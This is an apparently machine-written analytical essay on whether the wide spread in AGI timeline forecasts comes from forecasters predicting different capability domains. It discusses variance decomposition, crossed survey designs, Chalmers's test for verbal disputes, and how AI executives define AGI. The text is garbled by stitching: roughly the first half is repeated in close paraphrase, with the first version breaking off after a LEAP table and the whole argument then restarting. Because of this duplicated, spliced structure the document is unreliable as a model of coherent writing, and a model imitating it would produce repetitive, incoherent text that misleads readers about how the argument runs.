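# Do AGI forecasts differ because forecasters are predicting different capabilities?

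## The claim, its rival and how to tell them apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do all or a large part of the work people do, about as well as they can. Researchers, company heads and forecasters regularly publish predictions of when it will arrive. Nobody has settled what would count as AGI, and Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the term's meaning has changed since only technical papers used it.

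Forecasts of AGI are decades apart. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AGI had already arrived, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date was 2050, assuming AGI comes before 2100. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2116.

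The domain explanation is that most of the spread in AGI dates comes from forecasters predicting different capability domains. A capability domain is a kind of work that an AI might do, such as software, mathematics, office work or physical work. If the explanation is right, someone who says 2028 and someone who says 2050 could both expect AI to take over programming around 2028 and building work around 2050. Their dates should then nearly match when both are asked about programming.

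The rival explanation is within-domain disagreement, in which forecasters give different dates for the same milestone because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. On this explanation, two forecasters who disagree about AGI will still give very different dates when both are asked about the same programming milestone.

Checking the claim requires a number for "most", and more than half of the variance in forecasts is a reasonable reading. Both explanations could also be wrong, because forecasters might have the same domain in mind but picture different events in it.

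### Who says what

Matt Wesney gives the plainest statement of the domain explanation in Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), an essay on a personal website. Wesney sorts AGI into three levels and writes that the variance in public timelines "traces almost entirely to conflation of these levels". In a second caption, Wesney attributes the variance largely to forecasters considering different domains. The essay is useful because it states the claim so strongly, but it is not an authoritative source, and its evidence is weaker than its wording suggests.

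The three levels make the claim harder to test because they differ in more than domain. "Digital AGI" means human-level performance on all screen-based work, which Wesney expects in 2031–34. "Transformative AGI" means AI that has restructured the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution (2038–48). "Full HLMI", short for high-level machine intelligence, means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (2043–50 or later). Going from Digital AGI to Full HLMI adds physical work, which is a change of domain, but it also raises the standard from matching people to beating them on quality and price. Transformative AGI is defined by its effect on the economy. So even if the levels could account for the whole spread in forecasts, domain might account for only part of it.

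Wesney also gives dates by kind of work, which comes closer to the claim:

| Kind of work | Wesney's range |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 2026–2028 |
| Knowledge work | 2028–2033 |
| Scientific discovery | 2030–2038 |
| Physical robotics | 2033–2045 |
| Full automation of labour | 2045–2116 or later |

These ranges cover nearly all of the public spread, so differences in domain are large enough to produce it. But one person filled in the whole table, and Futures of Intelligence has no data on whether other forecasters would fill it in the same way, which is the point in dispute. Wesney relies instead on the 2023 survey, where the median moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question changed from every task to every occupation. Both questions cover all human work, so a difference in domain is unlikely to explain the shift.

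In a footnote to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential model of AI timelines in 2020, writes that people with the very shortest timelines, one or two years, are disproportionately likely to be forecasting a milder version of AGI. This supports the idea that differing definitions widen the range of forecasts at the short end. But "milder" suggests a lower bar, which need not mean a different domain. Cotra's main argument points to the opposite effect, in which a shared term can hide a real disagreement. Many people who worry little about AI now also forecast AGI soon, but Cotra suspects that they expect any transformation of the physical world to be very far off.

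Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that differing definitions drive "some, but not all" of the disagreement. They add that even with definitions and information held constant, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They attribute the rest of the disagreement to a few questions of fact, mainly whether scaling up existing methods will be enough to reach AGI, how fast AI would then spread through the economy, and how quickly its abilities would grow after reaching human level. Language models drafted most of this synthesis of published work, and the RAND team checked it. It gives no estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from definitions, so "some, but not all" could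 mean 10% or 90%.

### Five sources of spread

The difficulty is partly that "definition" covers several things. A difference in domain is only one of at least five reasons why two AGI dates can differ.

The simplest difference is in domain, meaning the kinds of work a definition covers. The AGI question in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a machine could qualify without being able to fix a pipe. Wesney's Full HLMI also covers physical work such as plumbing.

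Definitions also differ in their threshold, meaning how well, how cheaply or how completely the AI must do the work. Under LEAP's definition, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Changing any one of these figures could change the forecast date even if the domain stayed the same. Sarma and colleagues list definitions that differ in this way. One requires AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, and another requires AI that matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

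In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates threshold from domain. The post takes two domains, AI research and AI production (the chips, factories and power plants that AI runs on), and sets three thresholds in each. At adequacy, machines can just barely keep the work going without humans. At parity, taking away the AIs would slow the work more than taking away the people. At supremacy, taking away the people would speed it up. Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year of that. The same person could therefore truthfully give dates about three years apart for AI research alone, depending on the threshold. Cotra thinks that for people whose timelines are a few years long, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median. But three years is only a small part of the gap between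 a forecast of 2028 and one of 2050.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when an AI with some capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and when it starts to have measurable effects on the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. People also disagree about how long the lag will be for AI, and clearer definitions won't settle that disagreement.

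Some of the spread comes from the statistic quoted or the date of asking. A "timeline" usually means a median, the year by which a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and for a group it means the middle member's answer. LEAP's 2050 is a conditional median. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median year if that happens. Someone who held exactly those two views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their chance would reach 50% only when the conditional figure reached 62.5%. The experts' conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them puts the ordinary median at about 2057, seven years later with no change of opinion. The gap between 2050 and 2065 reflects how unsure the typical expert is, and is not much of a guide to how far the experts are from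 each other.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved his median date for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone was the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported the change only about three months after the earlier figure. That November his colleague Eli Lifland moved from about 2030 to 2027 on a harder milestone, an AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individual forecasters over time, and everyone in it who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, after a year in which nearly all the movement had been towards later ones. Comparing one person's forecast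 from spring 2026 with another's from that November therefore mixes a difference between the people with a difference in what they had seen. Averages can also shift because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind, as the same post points out.

That leaves real disagreement about progress, which forecasters can have even when they are predicting the same milestone with the same evidence available. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought that the AI that outdoes the best researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That same month, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to their forecast and the evidence behind it in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and put the chance under 50%, though "not so far under".

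Definitions of AGI can differ in threshold or deployment as well as in domain. So even if definitions accounted for nearly all the spread in AGI dates, the domain explanation could still be false, because the spread might come from differences in threshold or deployment.

### Measuring domain's share

There is a standard way to put a number on the domain explanation. Let Y be the number of years until AGI in a given forecast, and D the domain that the forecaster had in mind. The law of total variance splits the spread in two:

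Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|D]) + E[Var(Y|D)]

The left-hand side is the total variance, the average squared distance between each forecast and the overall average. Var(E[Y|D]) is the variance there would be if every forecaster gave the average answer for their domain, so it measures how far apart the domains are. E[Var(Y|D)] is the average variance within a domain, which is what remains when everyone is forecasting the same kind of work. Domain's share of the variance is Var(E[Y|D]) divided by the total.

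Suppose six forecasters expect AGI in 2, 3, 4, 16, 17 and 18 years. Their average forecast is 10 years, and the variance is 49.7. A newspaper reader would see two camps, one expecting AGI within a few years and the other in the 2040s. If the forecasters had two domains in mind, A and B, we can compare two ways the same six forecasts might divide between them.

| Domain A | Domain B | Averages | Variance between domains | Variance within domains | Domain's share |
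|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 16, 17, 18 | 3 and 17 | 49.0 | 0.7 | 99% |
| 2, 4, 17 | 3, 16, 18 | 7.7 and 12.3 | 5.4 | 44.2 | 11% |

In the top row, the two camps appear to disagree only because one is predicting when A will arrive and the other is predicting B. Within each camp, forecasts agree to within a couple of years. In the bottom row, each domain has its own optimists and pessimists about 15 years apart, so knowing which domain a forecaster had in mind helps very little in predicting their date. The spread of public dates is identical in both rows, so a list of AGI dates can't show which explanation is right unless it also records what each person was predicting.

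The share can mislead in three ways. If the forecasters who date B also use a stricter threshold, the threshold's effect will be counted in the domain's share. Variance squares distances, so a single date like 2116 can outweigh all the others. Splitting the forecasters into smaller groups can also raise the share. If each of the six had their own group, on the ground that no two people mean quite the same thing by AGI, the variance within groups would be zero, and definition would "explain" 100% of the spread whatever the forecasters believed.

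### When forecasters choose their own milestone

A high share can mislead even when the labels are right and the groups are sensible, because people who give public dates usually pick their own milestone. In the top row of the table, where domain's share was 99%, each person was asked about only A or only B. If they were now asked about the other milestone, the three who gave 2, 3 and 4 years for A might say that B will take one year longer, giving 3, 4 and 5. The three who gave 16, 17 and 18 years for B might say that A will come one year sooner, giving 15, 16 and 17.

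The twelve forecasts now have a variance of 43.2. They average 9.5 years for A and 10.5 for B, so the variance between domains is 0.25, and domain's share of the total has dropped from 99% to less than 1%. The six forecasters agree on the gap between the domains but disagree by more than a decade about when each will be reached. The earlier share was high because the optimists had all happened to forecast A.

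The forecasters who dated A could instead have given 16, 17 and 18 years for B, and those who dated B could have given 2, 3 and 4 years for A. The share would still have been 99%. The original six forecasts don't show which of these two outcomes would occur.

Cotra's footnote is a reason to take this seriously with real forecasters. If people with the shortest timelines tend to choose less demanding milestones, comparing public dates can't show how much of the difference comes from the milestone and how much from the expected speed of progress. Self-selection can also hide the fact that forecasters are predicting progress in different domains. For example, an optimist forecasting robotics and a pessimist forecasting software may both say 2032.

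The remedy is a crossed design, a survey in which the same people forecast several domains. The answers show how much forecasts vary between domains for the same person and between people for the same domain. They also show whether people disagree about the gap between domains. Two forecasters might agree on 2028 for software, while one expects capable robots by 2030 and the other by 2050. They disagree about transfer, the degree to which progress in one domain brings progress in another. This disagreement falls under the rival explanation, because they give different dates for the same milestone in physical work. But if one is known publicly for the software date and the other for the robot date, they will seem to differ only because they are forecasting different domains.

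LEAP comes part of the way to a crossed design. In April and May 2026 the panel gave dates for AGI and also for a software milestone, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on programming tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Here are the medians for the experts and for the superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments:

| Group | Software milestone | AGI (if before 2100) |
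|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2047 |

Changing the question moves the forecast date by about 20 years, compared with two or three years for changing the group. This appears to support the domain explanation, but I would not rely on it too heavily.

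## The claim, its rival and how to tell them apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do all or much of the work people do, about as well as they can. Researchers, company heads and forecasters regularly publish predictions of when it will arrive. There is no agreed definition of AGI, and Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the term's meaning has shifted since it was used only in technical papers.

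The dates given for AGI are very far apart. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had already arrived, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2116.

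The domain explanation is that most of the spread in AGI dates comes from forecasters predicting different capability domains. A capability domain is a kind of work that an AI might do, such as software, mathematics, office work or physical work. If the explanation is right, someone who says 2028 and someone who says 2050 could both expect AI to take over programming around 2028 and building work around 2050. If both were asked only about programming, their dates should nearly match.

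The rival explanation is within-domain disagreement, in which forecasters give different dates for the same milestone in the same domain because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. If this is right, two forecasters who disagree about AGI will still give very different dates when asked about the same programming milestone.

"Most" can reasonably be read as more than half of the variance, which makes the claim possible to check. The domain explanation and its rival could both be wrong. Forecasters might, for example, have the same domain in mind but picture different events in it.

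### Who says what

Matt Wesney states the domain explanation most plainly in Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), an essay on a personal website. Wesney sorts AGI into three levels and writes that the variance in public timelines "traces almost entirely to conflation of these levels". A second caption attributes the variance largely to forecasters considering different domains. The essay is useful because it makes the claim without hedging, but it is not an authoritative source, and its evidence is weaker than its wording suggests.

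Wesney's three levels differ in more than domain. "Digital AGI" means human-level performance on all screen-based work, which Wesney expects in 2031–34. "Transformative AGI" means AI that has restructured the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution (2038–48). "Full HLMI", short for high-level machine intelligence, means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (2043–50 or later). Going from Digital AGI to Full HLMI adds physical work, which changes the domain, but it also raises the standard from matching people to beating them on quality and price. Transformative AGI is defined by its effect on the economy. So even if the levels account for the whole spread in forecasts, domain might account for only part of it.

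Wesney also gives dates by kind of work, which comes closer to the claim:

| Kind of work | Wesney's range |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 2026–2028 |
| Knowledge work | 2028–2033 |
| Scientific discovery | 2030–2038 |
| Physical robotics | 2033–2045 |
| Full automation of labour | 2045–2116 or later |

These ranges cover nearly all of the public spread, so differences in domain are large enough to produce it. But one person filled in the whole table. The dispute is over whether other forecasters would fill it in the same way, and Futures of Intelligence has no data on that. Wesney relies instead on the 2023 survey, where the median was 2047 for the question about every task and 2116 for the question about every occupation. Both questions cover all human work, so a difference in domain can hardly explain the gap.

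Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential model of AI timelines in 2020, writes in a footnote to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026) that people with the very shortest timelines, one or two years, are disproportionately likely to be forecasting a milder version of AGI. This supports the idea that differing definitions widen the spread of forecasts at the short end. But "milder" suggests a lower bar, which need not mean a different domain. Cotra's main argument suggests an opposite effect, in which using the same term can hide a real disagreement. Many people who worry little about AI now give short dates for AGI too, but Cotra suspects they think any transformation of the physical world is very far off.

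Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the most considered verdict in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from RAND, an American policy research organisation. They conclude that differing definitions drive "some, but not all" of the disagreement. Even with definitions and information held constant, they write, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They attribute the rest of the disagreement to a few questions of fact, chiefly whether scaling up existing methods will be enough to reach AGI, how fast AI would then spread through the economy, and how quickly its abilities would grow after reaching human level. The report is a synthesis of published work, and language models drafted most of it before the RAND team checked it. It doesn't estimate how much of the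 disagreement comes from definitions, so "some, but not all" could mean 10% or 90%.

### Five sources of spread

"Definition" covers several things, which is part of the difficulty. Two AGI dates can differ for at least five reasons, and domain is only one of them.

The simplest difference between definitions is in domain, the kinds of work they cover. The AGI question in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so a machine could qualify without being able to fix a pipe. Wesney's Full HLMI also includes physical work such as plumbing.

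Definitions also set a threshold for how well, how cheaply or how completely the AI must do the work. LEAP requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Changing any of these figures could change the forecast date, even if the domain stayed the same. Sarma and colleagues list definitions that differ in much this way. One requires AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, while another requires AI that matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

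In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates threshold from domain. The post sets three thresholds in each of two domains, AI research and AI production (the chips, factories and power plants that AI runs on). At adequacy, machines can just barely keep the work going without humans. At parity, taking away the AIs would slow the work more than taking away the people. At supremacy, taking away the people would speed it up. Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year of that. The same person could therefore give dates about three years apart for one domain without changing their view. Cotra reckons that for people whose timelines are a few years long, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median. But a three-year difference would explain only a small part of the gap between a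 forecast of 2028 and one of 2050.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events: an AI with some capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; people put it to wide use; and it begins to have measurable effects on the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. People also disagree about how long the lag will be for AI, and clearer definitions won't settle that.

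Some of the spread in forecasts comes from which statistic is quoted or when forecasters were asked. A "timeline" is usually a median, the year by which a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and a group's timeline is its middle member's answer. LEAP's 2050 is a conditional median. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median year if that happens. Someone who held exactly those two views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and their chance would reach 50% only when the conditional figure reached 62.5%. The experts' conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them puts the ordinary median at about 2057, seven years later with no change of opinion. The gap between 2050 and 2065 reflects the typical expert's own uncertainty and doesn't measure how much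 the experts disagree.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved one median from late 2029 to mid-2028. It was his median for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came only about three months after the earlier figure. In November his colleague Eli Lifland moved from about 2030 to 2027 on a harder milestone, an AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers, in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individual forecasters over time. Everyone in it who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, after a year in which only one of them had done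 so. Comparing a spring 2026 forecast with one from that November therefore mixes differences between people with differences in what the forecasters had seen. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* also makes clear that averages can shift because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind.

The remaining explanation is that forecasters disagree about progress. In a small example from November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought that an AI that outdoes the best researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz responded to their forecast and the evidence behind it that same month, and put the chance under 50%, though "not so far under". They disagreed even though they were considering the same milestone and had the same evidence.

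Two definitions of AGI can cover the same domains but differ in their thresholds or deployment requirements. So even if definitions accounted for nearly all the spread in AGI dates, the domain explanation could still be false.

### Measuring domain's share

There is a standard way to put a number on the domain explanation. Let Y be the number of years until AGI in a given forecast, and D the domain that the forecaster had in mind. The law of total variance splits the spread in two:

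Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|D]) + E[Var(Y|D)]

The left-hand side is the average squared distance between each forecast and the overall average. Var(E[Y|D]) is the variance if every forecaster gave the average answer for their domain, so it measures how far apart the domains are. E[Var(Y|D)] is the average variance inside a domain, which is what remains when everyone is talking about the same kind of work. Dividing the between-domain term by the total gives the share of the variance due to domain.

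Six forecasters might expect AGI in 2, 3, 4, 16, 17 and 18 years. Their average forecast is 10 years, and the variance is 49.7. A newspaper reader would probably see two camps, one expecting AGI within a few years and the other in the 2040s. If the forecasters had two domains in mind, A and B, here are two ways the six forecasts might divide between them.

| Domain A | Domain B | Averages | Variance between domains | Variance within domains | Domain's share |
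|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 16, 17, 18 | 3 and 17 | 49.0 | 0.7 | 99% |
| 2, 4, 17 | 3, 16, 18 | 7.7 and 12.3 | 5.4 | 44.2 | 11% |

In the top row, there appear to be two camps only because some forecasters are predicting A and others B. Within each group, the dates agree to within a couple of years. In the bottom row, each domain has its own optimists and pessimists, 13 to 15 years apart, so you can infer very little about a forecaster's date from what they had in mind. The public spread is identical in both rows, so you cannot tell from a list of AGI dates which explanation is right unless the list also records what each person was predicting.

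The share can mislead in three ways. If the people dating B also use a stricter threshold, the domain's share will include the threshold's effect. Variance squares distances from the mean, so a single date like 2116 can outweigh all the others. Dividing the forecasters into smaller groups can also raise the share. If each of the six forecasters were put in a separate group, on the ground that no two people mean quite the same thing by AGI, the variance within groups would be zero and definition would "explain" 100% of the spread, whatever the forecasters believed.

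### When forecasters choose their own milestone

A high share can mislead even when the labels are right and the groups are sensible, because people who give public dates usually pick their own milestone. In the top row of the table, domain's share was 99%, but nobody asked the people dating A about B, or the people dating B about A. If someone did, the three who gave 2, 3 and 4 years for A might say that B will take one year longer (3, 4 and 5), and the three who gave 16, 17 and 18 years for B might say that A will come one year sooner (15, 16 and 17).

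There are now twelve forecasts, with a variance of 43.2. The average is 9.5 years for A and 10.5 for B, so the variance between domains is 0.25, and domain's share of the total variance has dropped from 99% to less than 1%. The six people agreed all along about how far apart the domains were, but their forecasts for each domain differed by more than a decade. The optimists had all happened to choose to talk about A.

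Alternatively, the people dating A could have given 16, 17 and 18 years for B, and the people dating B could have given 2, 3 and 4 years for A. The share would still have been 99%, and we could not tell the two outcomes apart from the original six forecasts.

Cotra's footnote is a reason to take this seriously with real forecasters. If people with the shortest timelines tend to choose less demanding milestones, the choice of milestone may well be correlated with the expected speed of progress, and comparing public dates cannot separate the two. Self-selection can also hide the fact that forecasters are predicting capabilities in different domains. For example, an optimist forecasting robotics and a pessimist forecasting software may both say 2032.

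A crossed design, a survey in which the same people forecast several domains, can separate the two explanations. It shows how much forecasts change when the same person considers different domains, and how much they change when different people consider the same domain. It also shows whether people disagree about the gap between domains. For example, two forecasters might agree on 2028 for software, but one expects capable robots by 2030 and the other by 2050. They disagree about transfer, the degree to which progress in one domain brings progress in another. This disagreement counts as evidence for the rival explanation, because they give different dates for the same milestone in physical work. But if the public knows one of them for the software date and the other for the robot date, they will seem to differ only because they are forecasting different domains.

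LEAP comes part of the way to a crossed design. In April and May 2026 the panel gave dates for AGI and also for a software milestone, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. These are the medians for the experts and for the superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments:

| Group | Software milestone | AGI (if before 2100) |
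|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2047 |

The forecast dates differ by about 20 years between the two questions and by only two or three between the groups. This appears to favour the domain explanation, but the questions differ in threshold as well as domain. Completing an eight-hour task 80% of the time is a much lower bar than outperforming a top-10% professional at nearly everything in the job. Members of the same group could also be decades apart on both questions, which a median doesn't show. The gap between groups can also be larger, since the general public's median for the same software question was 2037, nine years later than the superforecasters'.

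### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test that needs no statistics. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. In William James's classic example, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and some onlookers argue over whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Distinguishing these two meanings settles the argument.

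One way to test whether a dispute is wholly verbal is to ban the disputed word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree, where agreeing on it would settle at least part of the original dispute. If no such sentence exists, the dispute was probably wholly verbal; otherwise it was not. Chalmers allows an exception for concepts so basic that a language has no other words for them, possibly including "good". AGI is hardly one of those, since there are plenty of other ways to describe what a machine can do.

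For arguments about what something is, Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and using numbered terms instead. AGI-1 could be an AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers, and AGI-2 an AI that meets LEAP's standard for desk work. The person who said 2027 and the person who said 2050 would each give a date for both, which is a crossed design with two respondents. If they agree on both dates, their original disagreement was about what "AGI" means.

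Chalmers also says that a dispute is verbal or substantive only for particular parties. Two people can disagree about a sentence because they use its words differently, while another two disagree about the facts, so there is no single answer to whether "the AGI debate" is verbal. The variance share is a kind of average over pairs, because variance is half the average squared difference between two forecasters drawn at random. Many disputes will be partly verbal. Agreement can also be merely verbal, when people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. Cotra suspects something close to this of the many people who now say AGI is near.

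The replacement words can be as ambiguous as the original. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra complains that people read phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in massively different ways, and proposes forecasting when an AI population could sustain itself if every human died. Chalmers's answer is to repeat the procedure on the new words. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, lists substitutes, including fully automated AI research and AI that is as adaptable as humans. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, specified a definition, test or threshold when they suggested that AGI was here. Without the word "AGI", it is hard to say what they were claiming, or whether anyone who gives a later date disagrees with them.

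### What each explanation predicts

Suppose we asked everyone who has published an AGI date to give separate dates for software, office work and physical work, using the same threshold and stage of deployment for each. If the domain explanation is right, the answers to each question will cluster together, and the cluster for physical work will be years or decades later than the one for software. We could then infer from a forecaster's public AGI date which kind of work they had in mind, but almost nothing about how they would answer the software question. If the rival is right, the answers to every question will be spread about as widely as the public dates are, and forecasters who give early dates for software will also give early dates for physical work.

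Past forecasts of milestones that have already come due can provide evidence without a new survey. If the domain explanation is right, forecasters who dated the same specific achievement in a single domain should have given similar dates, even if they were all wrong. Widely scattered dates would count against the explanation.

Another test is how forecasters respond to new evidence. People who share a view of AI progress should shift their dates for a given milestone by similar amounts when they learn the same thing. If one person's date moves by three years and another's hardly changes, they probably already had different views of progress.

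Some results would count against both explanations. If the dates stay scattered when everyone is asked about software, and converge only once the question specifies how well and how cheaply the AI must do the job, then the threshold was responsible. If they converge only when the question separates an AI that exists from one in wide use, then deployment was responsible. A mixed result is also quite possible, with near agreement on software and wide disagreement on robots. In that case, asking everyone about the same kind of work would resolve the disagreement about software but not about physical work.

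## What AI company leaders mean when they date AGI

The AGI dates that reach the most people come from executives at AI companies, usually in interviews. Several have also explained what they mean by AGI, so their dates allow a first test of the domain explanation. The table lists nine statements in order. In the last column, phrases such as "five to ten years" are converted to calendar years, counted from the date of the statement.

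| Speaker | When | What would count as AGI | Date given | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two to three years | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | August 2025 | All human cognitive abilities | Five to ten years | 2030–35 |
| Shane Legg | December 2025 | "Minimal AGI": the cognitive things people can typically do | 50% chance by 2028 | 2028 |
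| Shane Legg | December 2025 | "Full AGI": everything human cognition can achieve | Three to six years after minimal AGI | 2031–34 |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities, plus physical intelligence | Five to ten years | 2031–36 |
| Jensen Huang | Spring 2026 | An AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars | Already here | – |
| Greg Brockman | Spring 2026 | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | A couple of years | By about 2028 |
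| Demis Hassabis | May 2026 | Not stated | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–31 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

### The definitions behind the dates

Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, gave the most careful definitions, on the company's podcast. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he describes a two-stage test for minimal AGI. The AI first takes a large set of tasks for which researchers know how people typically perform, and a single failure disqualifies it. A team with full access to the inside of the system then spends a month or two looking for any ordinary cognitive task that it can't do. Minimal AGI therefore has to match typical human performance on every ordinary cognitive task. Full AGI also requires the most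 extraordinary things people have done with their minds, such as inventing new theories in physics or writing great symphonies.

Brockman's definition allows more gaps in ability than Legg's. According to R&D World, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and would reach it within a couple of years. He said that by then it would handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, but would still be "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at some very basic ones. Such an AI could meet Brockman's definition but fail Legg's, although both are about cognitive work.

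Huang set a much lower bar when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here. R&D World describes his working definition as an agent that creates a viral app worth $1 billion and then fades away. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. He didn't define AGI when he made his September claim, as the AGI Society complained, so this interview is the better guide to what he means. Legg has rejected a similar test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. He called it quite narrow, because a trading algorithm might pass it and be able to do nothing else.

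Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person working remotely could do. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The wording in the table comes from remarks at Davos, which the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) quotes at second hand.

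Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his fullest definition of AGI to Kantrowitz at Davos in January 2026. Kantrowitz had told him that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished everyone would agree that AGI had already gone by. Hassabis firmly disagreed and said that AGI should not become a marketing term. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his answer at length. He said that AGI must have every cognitive ability that humans have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. It should be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a completely new genre of art. He then added physical intelligence, the control over the body that elite athletes have, and said that robotics was still a long way from it.

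### Did Hassabis change the definition or the date?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, compared that answer with one Hassabis gave at Stanford a few months later. Hassabis said there that AGI was only a few years away, in about 2030, plus or minus a year. McDowell's (2026) transcript has the same words, except that a software error split the year into "20, 30". Marcus converts January's five to ten years into 2031–36, which overlaps the Stanford range only in 2031, and treats the two answers as rival timelines.

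The domain explanation could account for the difference between Hassabis's January and Stanford forecasts if he had a narrower target in mind at Stanford, where he did not repeat his definition. If he thought in January that robotics would be the last part of AGI to arrive, and then left out physical intelligence at Stanford, he could have given an earlier date without changing his mind about the speed of progress.

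His earlier statements make this unlikely. PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* reported that Hassabis also gave five to ten years in August 2025. His definition then covered only cognitive abilities, and adding physical intelligence in January didn't change his forecast. He may not have expected robots to delay AGI for long. Stellar Moments summarises another interview from Davos, in which he said a breakthrough in physical intelligence was 18 months to two years away. A breakthrough is far short of a robot athlete, but the remark doesn't suggest that robotics accounted for most of the five to ten years.

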